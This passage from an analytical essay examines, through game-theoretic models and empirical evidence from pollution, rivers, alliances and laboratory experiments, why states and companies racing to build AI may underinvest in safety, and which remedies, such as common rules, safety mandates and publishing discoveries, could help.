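| $1 trillion | Too expensive | Worth buying |
| $3 trillion | Too expensive | Worth buying |
| $10 trillion | Too expensive | Too expensive |

Acting alone, the United States would lower the risk from 1.85 to 1.75 percent. The best level for all countries is 1.55 percent. Self-interest is enough to lead it to take the first measure but not the next two.

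The $400 billion programme is also weak evidence of what states would do in a race. In the detailed estimate behind that figure, about $299 billion of the $320 billion total goes to protection against pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety. Vaccines and wastewater monitoring cost money, but they don't put a country behind its rivals. A government might pay for them and still refuse to delay a weapon by six months.

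If the programme is such a bargain for Americans, the public-good effect can't explain why the United States hasn't adopted it. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the country is seriously underspending even by its own standards. So a government may neglect a danger for reasons unrelated to other countries, and not every case of neglect is evidence of free riding. But this also means that self-interest may not be enough to keep states careful.

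### What safety costs

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) studies a single decision-maker who has no rivals and pays for all the safety work. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. If the danger comes within the next two decades, it could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones concludes that at least 1 percent a year is justified in most scenarios, even if the decision-maker gives no weight to future generations. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

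The optimal amount to spend depends heavily on how much safety the money buys. In a March 2025 draft, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone and that spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal amount is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

This looks much too high. By our calculation, it would cost the average American about $134,000 over the decade and lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The draft seems to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. If we measure both in years, the same assumptions justify no spending.

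Shulman and Thornley reach a more favourable result mainly because they expect safety to be much cheaper. They assume $400 billion can lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Under the assumptions in Jones's draft, the same reduction would cost the United States about $9 trillion. Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI. Whether self-interest is enough to make a state careful depends on that cost as well as on the size of the disaster.

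Jones's decision-maker also has an internalised share of 1, meaning it counts the full benefit of safety spending. Even with the units corrected, the model would give the amount people should spend if they all acted together, and one state among several would have reason to spend less.

### Disasters that are worse than losing

In the main race model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in a short section on political systems, where they suppose that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. They find that races tend to become safer as states, on average, mind disasters more. They also find that a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. They don't examine how minding disasters more changes the public-good effect.

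We can work this out for the case in which neither state knows any capabilities. Suppose that a disaster is worth −C to each state instead of 0. An extra unit of safety then also saves the state from part of the loss C, whoever wins. What a state gives up for safety stays the same, because C has no effect on the difference between winning and losing. The bracket in the earlier formula was 1 − η(1 − γ), and the formula now becomes

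s* = min{1, μ[1 + C − η(1 − γ)] / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)])}.

We calculated these figures from the model; they do not appear in the journal article. At an enmity of 0.9, lowering the safety weight γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the bracket from 1 to 0.55 when C is 0, but only from 10 to 9.55 when C is 9. The public-good effect therefore cuts safety by 45 percent in the first case and 4.5 percent in the second, before we apply the cap at full safety.

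In many races the cap matters long before C reaches 9. The next table gives the disaster risk in the race from the earlier sections, where μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and the better performer always wins.

| Loss from a disaster (C) | Only the winner's safety counts (γ = 1) | Both count equally (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

A C of 0.7 is not extreme. Winning this race is worth 1 and losing it safely is worth 0.1, so the drop from a safe loss to a disaster is about as large as the drop from a win to a safe loss. If both states value the outcomes this way, they take every precaution and the public-good effect disappears.

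The internalised share is misleading here, because a state becomes more careful even as its share of the benefit falls. When only the winner's safety counts, raising C from 0 to 9 lowers the share from 91 to 52 percent, because each state's precautions now also save its rival from a terrible loss. But the state itself gains ten times as much as before from each unit of safety, and how careful it is depends on that gain compared with what it gives up.

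But the prospect of a terrible disaster doesn't make every race safe. Suppose only the winner's safety counts and μ is 0.1, so that cutting corners matters much more than capability. With an enmity of 0.9 and a C of 9, both states choose a safety level of only 0.56, which leaves a 44 percent risk of disaster. Each expects a payoff of about −3.7, compared with 0.55 if both were fully safe. They are reckless because a slightly more careful state would almost certainly lose, not because either is free-riding on the other's precautions.

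If both states' safety counted equally, the formula would not apply to this race, because either state would do better by being fully safe and letting the other win, as in the most decisive even races.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think countries can't slow down an AI race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Bob and Sally were in a prisoner's dilemma when each did better by refusing to pay, whatever the other did. If the AI race has the same structure, mutual restraint can't last without outside pressure.

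Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that whether a state's own stake is enough to make it careful depends on how bad the shared harm is. In their model, two countries each choose between a careful pace and a faster one. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still has a probability x of coming first, where x is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c.

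A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is more than c, each country will accelerate whatever the other does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, each country will be careful as long as it expects the other to be.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then brings an advantage of 16. The table shows what one country can expect at two levels of the shared cost.

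| | Both careful | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| Shared cost of 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 66 rather than 60 if the rival is careful, and 50 rather than 34 if the rival accelerates. When the cost is 30, a country will be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but will accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, because it then gets 30 rather than 14. Economists call this a coordination game. Each country needs some assurance that the other will be careful before it can safely be careful itself.

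In this model, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium even if the shared cost is enormous. One reckless country brings the whole cost on both, so the other avoids none of it by being careful. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold. Suppose the cost were 30 when one country accelerated and 50 when both did. A country facing a reckless rival would then get 10 by accelerating and 14 by being careful, so both countries would be careful. Two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one, so the original model may be too pessimistic about what a country would do alone.

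Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI could arrive in any round and countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. If AGI is unlikely to come soon, these earnings matter more than the prize, so restraint is easier to maintain if careful development is more profitable in the meantime.

### How bad the disaster has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field. A state can pause, which makes its project completely safe, or race, which makes it faster but leaves a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. As in the extension above, a disaster can do more harm than winning is worth. The harm, C, is measured in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

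They describe four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race because they fear the other's victory more than a disaster. In Trust, both will pause if each believes the other will, but both may also race. In Safe Harmony, both pause even without that belief. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races.

We used the paper's formulas to calculate where two equally capable states move from one world to the next.

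| Type of race | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, luck matters little | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, luck matters little | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values, the states are in the world of Trust. In the first row, mutual restraint would be possible if a disaster were twice as bad as victory is good, but certain only if it were about nine times as bad. A government that expects a disaster to cause human extinction might easily put C above 9, while one that expects a serious but temporary loss of control might not.

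Roussel and colleagues let states choose only between a full pause and a race with a fixed 15 percent risk, which may make restraint look easier than it is. In *Racing to the Precipice* and other models with a sliding scale of safety, states can make small cuts to safety. A state that would never accept a 15 percent risk might still accept 1 percent to get slightly ahead, and its rival might then do the same.

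*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a similar pattern when firms can change speed at any time. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the technology is dangerous only while it is ahead of that research. Two firms can avoid all risk by advancing no faster than safety research. Suppose full speed raises a firm's own profits by 4 percent a year, a rival's full speed lowers them by 2 percent a year, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms are.

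In this example, the firms race if the risk of disaster is below 1 percent a year. They both prefer this because racing together makes their profits grow 1 percentage point faster than keeping pace with safety. Between 1 and 2 percent, both would prefer to go slowly together, but racing is also an equilibrium. Above 2 percent, going slowly together is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because a firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept going at full speed. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because the firms then give up less growth by waiting for it.

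Restraint may also come too late. In this model, a technology that is ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause. If it is very far ahead, firms that paused would still face the danger and earn less for a long time. They may then prefer to keep racing, even though they would have gone slowly from a safer starting point.

These models give fairly strong reasons to reject the claim that an AI race must be a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't show that the present race isn't one. Whether it is one depends on how likely and how bad governments think a disaster would be, and nobody has measured this well.

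### Leaders who doubt the danger

A disaster can deter a government only if the government believes it might happen. Suppose two equally capable states in the model by Roussel and colleagues thought racing carried a 1.5 percent risk instead of 15 percent. By our calculation, mutual restraint would be possible only if C were above about 25, compared with 1.6 at 15 percent.

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing. They point to polls in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, and new government institutes for AI safety. This is good evidence that governments have noticed the danger, but weaker evidence that they would give up a lead over a rival, because they sacrifice far less by testing AI systems and signing declarations than they would by pausing.

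One government that doubts the risk can be enough to start a race. In the RAND example, suppose one country puts the shared cost at 10 and the other at 30. The first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second would have preferred mutual restraint, but it will accelerate too once it realises that the first will. Abraham and colleagues therefore think that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risk and ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

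Disagreement about a technology's danger also makes reckless deployment more likely. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, the actors who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy the technology. If ten governments make honest but imperfect estimates, the most optimistic one will tend to move first, so the world could face a reckless project even if the average government is appropriately careful.

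### A weaker state may still gamble

A state that is far behind loses little by giving up its small chance of an ordinary victory. The world of Subversion shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the weaker state is behind by twice the advantage it could gain from racing, luck matters little, the loser gets nothing, and a disaster is three times as bad as victory is good.

If both states pause, the weaker state wins 5 percent of the time. If the weaker state races while the leader pauses, it wins 18 percent of the time, though 15 percent of those victories end in disaster. Racing raises its expected payoff from 0.05 to 0.07 and lowers the leader's from 0.95 to 0.74. The leader still prefers to pause, because racing would expose it to more danger from its own project. The weaker state would prefer to pause only if C were above about 3.9.

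Less hostility can remove the temptation. Stafford and colleagues find that when competitors are only moderately adversarial, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the example above, a C of 3 would also be more than enough to deter the weaker state if it expected to keep half of the prize after losing.

### Harm that self-interest leaves out

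A state or company with enough at stake to be careful will still choose the level of safety that serves its own interests. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms both prefer to race when the risk of disaster is 0.9 percent a year, which adds up to 36 percent over fifty years. The firms accept this risk because a disaster costs them only their future profits. The paper notes that firms would find restraint easier if they also counted some of the losses to society.

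Most governments also give little weight to foreigners and people not yet born. Jones finds that even modest concern for future generations substantially raises the best level of spending on safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that this neglect matters less than it seems, because a government that funded every measure worth its cost to the present generation would reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by almost as much as one that put future generations first.

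A state's own stake could plausibly be enough to make it careful if cheap precautions can remove most of the risk. This is less convincing if the remaining risk is expensive to remove, as with the measures costing $1 trillion and $3 trillion. Some precautions also do little for anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges that would help survivors rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe, and suggest that governments should fund them only as far as present citizens are willing to pay to benefit later generations.

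## Evidence that states and people provide less when they keep less of the benefit

In the models described so far, a state takes less care when it keeps less of the benefit relative to the cost. Nobody can test this directly in a race for a catastrophic technology, because such races are rare and secret, and outsiders can't see how much of the harm a government takes into account. Researchers have better data on air pollution, rivers and military alliances, where they can estimate how much of the benefit a state keeps. In laboratory experiments, they can set the share each participant keeps.

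### Sulphur and nitrogen oxides in Europe

Power stations, factories and vehicles release sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which form acids in the air and damage lakes and forests. These pollutants can stay in the air for days and come down in another country. Emery-Xu and colleagues use them in a footnote as a real example of the public-good effect, writing that states have cut sulphur far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because γ is far higher for sulphur. They cite Sandler (1998), *Global and regional public goods*, but that article lists a high share of national benefits as only one of several conditions that help countries act together. Others include certainty about the harm and a small number of essential participants.

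Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, compared sulphur and nitrogen oxide pollution in 25 European countries. A 1994 version with the same title, by Murdoch and Sandler, covers 26 countries and prints the data. A network of monitoring stations tracked where each country's pollution came down. For example, Belgium released 226,000 tons of sulphur in 1985, and 42,800 tons of it, or 19 percent, fell on Belgium itself. Most of the rest blew into neighbouring countries or out of the region. Less than 1 percent of Belgium's nitrogen oxides fell on Belgium.

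We calculated the averages and totals in the next table from the country figures.

| | Sulphur | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions that fell on the country that released them (average) | 25% | 4% |
| Change in total emissions, 1980–1990 | down 7.9 million tons (29%) | up 0.7 million tons |
| Largest source in 1980 | power stations (47%) | vehicles (54%) |

The public-good effect predicts this pattern. A treaty alone doesn't explain it, because seven countries had already cut sulphur by more than 30 percent by 1985, when governments signed the Helsinki Protocol and committed to a 30 percent cut.

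But the last row of the table suggests another explanation. A government that wants less sulphur can give orders to a few power stations, many of which it owned in the 1980s. To reduce nitrogen oxides, it has to change millions of cars and lorries. Murdoch and Sandler take this explanation seriously, and find that richer and freer countries cut sulphur more, while richer countries cut nitrogen oxides less, probably because traffic grows with income. Scientists were also less certain about the damage from nitrogen. Because there are only two pollutants and they differ in so many ways, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the internalised share.

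The share of the pollution that falls on the emitting country is also an imperfect measure of how much of the benefit it keeps. About half of the sulphur and four fifths of the nitrogen oxides fell outside the 26 countries, much of it presumably at sea, where it harmed few people. If we count only what fell within the 26 countries, the emitting country's average share is 53 percent for sulphur and 25 percent for nitrogen oxides, so the sulphur share is only about twice as large, instead of six or seven times. Nitrogen oxides also help form ozone near the ground, which mainly harms people in cities, including the emitting country's own. Governments therefore had more reason to reduce nitrogen oxides than the acid figures suggest.

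A better test is to compare countries that release the same pollutant. Murdoch and Sandler estimated how each country's sulphur cuts depended on its income, its political freedom, the share of its sulphur that fell at home and how much other countries' cuts reduced the sulphur arriving from abroad. After the treaty, a country cut about 89,000 tons more than the treaty required if 10 percentage points more of its sulphur fell at home. This result is only marginally significant, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. They found no reliable relationship for nitrogen oxides, but nearly every country's share was between 0 and 11 percent, so there was little variation to learn from.

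Country size may explain part of the sulphur result. A large country keeps more of its own pollution because the wind has to carry it further to reach the border, and it usually has more tons to cut. The estimates account for national income and the size of the required cut, but it is hard to separate these influences with only 26 countries.

The evidence that countries responded to each other's cuts is stronger than the evidence that they cut more when a larger share of their sulphur fell at home. Between 1980 and 1985, for every ton by which foreign cuts reduced the sulphur falling on a country, that country cut its own emissions by about 0.8 tons less. For cuts beyond the treaty's 30 percent, the figure was 3.9 tons. Since a quarter of a typical country's sulphur fell at home, 3.9 extra tons of emissions would put about one ton back on its own soil, cancelling what it had gained from its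 neighbours. The countries therefore seem to have been free-riding.

### Rivers and borders

Researchers can compare the same pollutant in rivers at different distances from a border. When a factory discharges sewage far inside a country, most of the people downstream are citizens, whereas most are foreigners if it does so just before the river leaves the country. River pollution also involves no prize for finishing first, so the contest effect that complicates technology races is absent.

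Sigman (2001), in *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers*, used data from United Nations monitoring stations to compare pollution in international and domestic rivers. According to Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, Sigman reported in the published version of the paper that pollution was 40 percent higher where rivers left a country.

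The estimates' main weakness is that they change when Sigman allows for fixed differences between countries. Countries with many international rivers may have dirtier water for other reasons, such as weaker regulation of all their rivers. Comparing stations within the same country removes this problem but leaves much less variation from which to estimate the effect.

The stations weren't a random sample either. *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (Sigman 2002), a companion paper on trade, reports that 96 of the 291 stations with suitable data were on or near an international border, and that most of those used in the analysis were in Europe. Upstream countries also have a reason to report their cleaner stretches of river and leave out dirtier ones. If they did, the true effect would be larger than measured.

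In the companion paper, Sigman tests whether countries that trade more with each other pollute their shared rivers less. A government that depends on a neighbour's market may give more weight to the neighbour's losses, or may have more ways to reach an agreement. Sigman's estimates imply that, outside the European Union, doubling the trade between two countries is associated with about 10 percent less pollution at monitoring stations downstream of the border. The result is sensitive to how the comparison is set up, so it is at best weak evidence that trade raises the internalised share.

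Grant and Langpap study rivers that cross state borders in the United States. Federal law sets the goals for water quality, but most states issue their own permits and decide how strictly to enforce them. They use data from randomly chosen sites in a national survey, so states couldn't influence the results by placing monitors where the water was clean. Water quality was 3.5 percent worse within 50 miles of the point where a river left a state than farther upstream.

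States' oversight of polluting firms was also 38 percent worse near these exits, and their conservation programmes were 9 percent worse. A river could be dirtier near a border for reasons unrelated to government, such as a large city upstream, but those reasons less easily explain why inspectors give the firms there less attention. The effect on the water is modest, though, perhaps because federal rules limit how far a state can neglect its neighbours.

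A border that moves is an even better test, because the river or factory stays put while the government's share of the harm changes. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, studied counties in Brazil that split, which put new borders across existing rivers. They could compare the same stretch of river before and after a split, which ruled out permanent differences between places as an explanation. Grant and Langpap cite this study as evidence that water quality drops at municipal boundaries.

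EPIC's *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers* studies the opposite change. It follows polluting firms in China through more than 3,000 township mergers between 2002 and 2008. A merger could put a firm that had been at the edge of one township in the middle of a larger one, so that people who had been outsiders became residents. The firm then received lower subsidies, paid more tax and polluted less. Its productivity also fell, while land prices and new housing increased near the old border.

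The Chinese study probably comes closest to isolating the public-good effect. The firms and their neighbours stayed where they were, and the government changed its policy when more of the victims became its own residents. A merger can also change other things, such as local officials' ability or their need for tax revenue, but it isn't obvious why these changes would matter most for polluting firms that used to be on a border.

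The same incentive applies when a country takes too much of a shared resource. A dam gives electricity and irrigation to the country that builds it, while countries downstream may lose water, silt and fish. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, found that major dams around the world are more common in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country. They also found some evidence that the pattern is weaker where countries have water treaties or where international lenders finance the dam. Geography may also explain part of the pattern, because good dam sites are often in hills near a river's source, and a statistical model can only partly correct for this.

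The river studies show that governments respond to how much of the harm falls on outsiders. But all these governments were dealing with familiar, local harms, so we can't infer from the studies how careful a government would be when its own survival is also at stake.

### Military alliances

An alliance is closer to this second situation, because every member has a great deal to lose. If one ally's army deters an attack on all of them, that army is a public good for the alliance. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser predicted that large members would carry a disproportionate share of the cost, because a large country has more to protect and so receives a larger part of the benefit of its own army. Once the large country has paid for its forces, a small ally is already fairly safe and has little reason to add much.

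They tested this on the 14 NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national income on defence, and Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between the size of an economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent, the second-highest share. At the time, it was fighting to keep its colonies in Africa, a war that mattered to Portugal but did little for its allies. The exception therefore fits the theory quite well, since Portugal was paying for something whose benefit it kept. We calculate that the correlation would have been 0.73 without Portugal.

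The United States had troops and commitments in Asia as well as Europe, so some of its 9 percent paid for aims that its European allies didn't share. The table of 1964 spending may therefore overstate how much the allies were free-riding on the United States.

The ranking is very different today. NATO estimates that in 2025 Poland spent about 4.5 percent of its GDP on defence, Lithuania 4.0 percent and Latvia 3.7 percent, compared with 3.2 percent in the United States and 2.0 percent in Spain and Belgium. The highest spenders are now countries close to Russia, some very small. One reason may be that troops stationed in Lithuania protect Lithuania much more than they protect Spain, so Lithuania keeps a larger share of the benefit than its size suggests. Another may be that Lithuania is in more danger. Spending figures alone can't separate these explanations, because in either case a country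 has more to gain from its own army.

Country size is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the benefit a country keeps. Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction works best when protection covers every ally equally, as a threat of nuclear retaliation against any attacker might, and less well when forces defend a particular piece of land. Safety in a race to build something that could kill everyone is more like protection that covers every ally equally.

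### Government spending on AI safety

Governments spend very little on making AI safe. In 2024, Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for an AI safety institute, or about 25 cents per Canadian and 0.0003 percent of GDP a year. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By contrast, Jones concluded that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year would be justified in most scenarios.

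Free riding is only one possible explanation for this gap. A government may also doubt that the danger is real, expect the companies that build AI to pay for making it safe, or not know what to buy. Free riding also cannot explain the part of the shortfall that remains when Shulman and Thornley count only American lives.

Budgets also don't measure how much speed a state gives up for safety. A government might spend almost nothing on safety and still accept a serious slowdown.

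Testing for free riding means checking whether governments spend less when others spend more, as Murdoch and Sandler did for sulphur. AI safety institutes don't obviously show this pattern. After the UK and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up their own within about a year. If they had only wanted to benefit from British and American research, they could have waited for the results. They may instead have wanted their own expertise or a say in international standards, which are both benefits a country keeps.

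### Public-goods games in the laboratory

Experimenters can set exactly how much each person gains from contributing, which governments can't do. In a typical public-goods game, each player has some tokens and decides how many to put into a group account. Each token a player keeps pays that player 1. Each token in the group account pays every player, including the one who gave it, the same amount. Because that amount is less than 1, a player who cares only about money should give nothing.

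Mark Isaac and James Walker varied both the payment and the number of players in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988). We added the internalised share, which is one divided by the number of players.

| Players | Return to each player from one token | Total benefit of the token | Internalised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 10% |
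| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 10% |

Comparing the second and third rows is a good test of the public-good effect. Each token given produces the same total benefit in both, but the giver keeps a quarter of it in a group of four and a tenth in a group of ten. The groups of four gave considerably more.

Between the second and fourth rows, the internalised share again falls from 25 to 10 percent, but each player still gets 0.75 back from a token, and the two kinds of group gave similar amounts. The players responded to what they got back compared with what they gave up, so the share alone isn't enough to predict what people do. In the race models, too, a state with a small share may be careful if the total benefit is large enough.

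However, raising a player's return in a game like this also raises everyone else's gain. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Susan Laury separated these two effects in *Private Costs and Public Benefits* (2002). In their game, a contributed token paid one amount to the giver and another to each of the other players, and they varied the two amounts independently. The giver's return was always less than the value of a kept token. People gave more when their own return was higher, as the public-good effect predicts. They also tended to give more when only the others' return was higher, which a purely selfish player would ignore.

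Players in these experiments usually give a substantial amount, although they tend to give less as the game goes on. Many people evidently count some of the benefit to strangers, so their internalised share is larger than their share of the money. If governments do the same, the models overstate the public-good effect. It isn't clear that governments do, because the players risk a few dollars and harm nobody by being generous, whereas a government that gives up a lead to protect foreigners has to justify this to its own citizens.

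### Race experiments

Public-goods games have no winner, but the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, has one. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) describe the rules and repeat the experiment with language models in place of people.

Two players choose between Safe and Unsafe in every round. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also pays more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, and lasts nine on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players get 50 each. But the winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose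 Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

About 340 people played, and they chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. Domingos and Han had planned to compare a maximum risk of 60 percent with one of 90 percent, and they found no clear difference between the two. The result about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis. Players were also more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so.

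The higher risk may have made so little difference partly because a small cut in safety is very profitable as long as the opponent doesn't respond. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who does the same earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59 in total. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one Unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99.

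This is good evidence of a contest effect, but the experiment can't show a public-good effect, because players bore the risk of their own choices. A test for that effect would have to keep the total loss from a setback the same and vary the other player's share of it. If players chose Unsafe more often when the other player bore more of the loss, the difference would be due to the public-good effect.

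Pham and colleagues ran the two-player game with seven language models. They differed far more from each other than from any single idea of how a competitor should behave. The table shows six of the models. The seventh, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
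| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was closest to the human average but responded to the race differently. The opponent's last move best predicted a person's next choice, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. The human players also varied much more among themselves than the copies of any one model did.

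We also don't know how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. The seven models may well have understood the game better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

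The wording of the instructions could reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, much as the human results would suggest. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

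## Remedies and which part of the problem each one changes

A remedy for underinvestment in safety can raise the share of the benefit that a state keeps, reduce the speed it loses by being careful, or shrink the prize for winning. The next table compares these changes using the earlier example, in which a state keeps a fifth of the benefit and gives up 10 in the race for each unit of safety. The best level of safety for all states is 5 units.

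| Change | Safety the state provides |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 units |
| Precautions no longer slow the state down | 1 unit |
| There is no prize | 1 unit |
| The state counts the whole benefit | 4.5 units |
| The state counts the whole benefit and there is no prize | 5 units |

The prize in this example is small. Removing it can matter much more, as it does in Gan's main calculation for three AI companies.

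### Common rules and one company's restraint

A common rule weakens both effects among the companies it binds, because they all slow down together. The next table compares a limit that binds all three of Gan's companies with the same limit adopted by one company alone. Without any limit, each company spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability and the disaster risk is 75 percent.

| Limit on computing power spent on capability | Rivals' share if one company adopts it alone | Disaster risk if one company adopts it | Disaster risk if it binds all three |
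|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

At the strictest limit, one company's restraint achieves 27 percent of what the common rule does. By our calculation, it removes about 41 percent of the cumulative hazard that the common rule would remove, because the rivals slow down a little too. But the other two companies are still dangerous enough to make a catastrophe more likely than not. Even a mild common rule, which may delay the end of the race by no more than 12 months, lowers the risk further, to 47 percent.

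When one company slows down slightly, its rivals don't always slow down too. Gan shows that they speed up if the prize is small compared with what companies keep whether they win or lose.

A promise by all three companies to go slowly would not hold without enforcement. At the common pace, another month of delay is worth far less than the racing hurdle, so each company would do better by breaking the promise.

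A government can enforce such a rule at home, but foreign developers may continue without it. In Gan's two-country model, the 0.06 percent limit would let a follower that starts six months behind overtake the leading country after about 13.6 months. If the leading country wants to stay ahead and keeps safety spending at 5 percent, its best constant limit is 2.5 percent. This limit lowers the global risk from 80 to 57 percent, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

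### Requiring more safety work

Governments may find it easier to require safety research than to limit speed. In Gan's model, if a rule makes companies raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the disaster risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. The companies respond by raising the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no computing power for customers. Better safety research makes each month of delay less valuable to them, so they are less willing to wait.

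We calculate that the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the states had kept their original speed, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Most of the remaining risk arises because spending five times as much on safety makes researchers learn only about 60 percent faster in this model, which still leaves them little time before the technology becomes very powerful. If the states also followed a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would bring the risk down to 4 percent.

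A safety requirement can make a product less safe if it applies to only some of the firms that build it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two share the revenue from the finished product.

Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 1, and adding *a* units of safety costs a company *a*²/2. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company makes a profit of 1.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 1.6 units. If the general-purpose company adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 1.6 units. The general-purpose company then makes a profit of 1.6 instead of 1.5, so it stops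 working on safety, and the product's safety falls from 2 units to 1.6.

A stricter rule for both firms avoids this. If the general-purpose company must provide at least 1.2 units and the finished product must have at least 2.4, each firm adds 1.2 units and makes a profit of 1.68. Both firms gain because each had been ignoring the revenue that its safety work brought to the other. Our example assumes that the firms always split the revenue equally. Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over the split and find the same two effects.

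### Publishing discoveries

In theory, AI companies would also slow down if they all published their capability discoveries immediately. Gan shows that this removes both reasons for racing. First, speed no longer improves a company's chance of winning the prize, because its rivals learn everything it learns. Second, a company that wants to finish a month earlier has to bring all three companies forward by a month, so it adds the full hazard of a faster race rather than the third it added before. Each company therefore faces the same choice as the whole industry and slows to the pace of the common rule.

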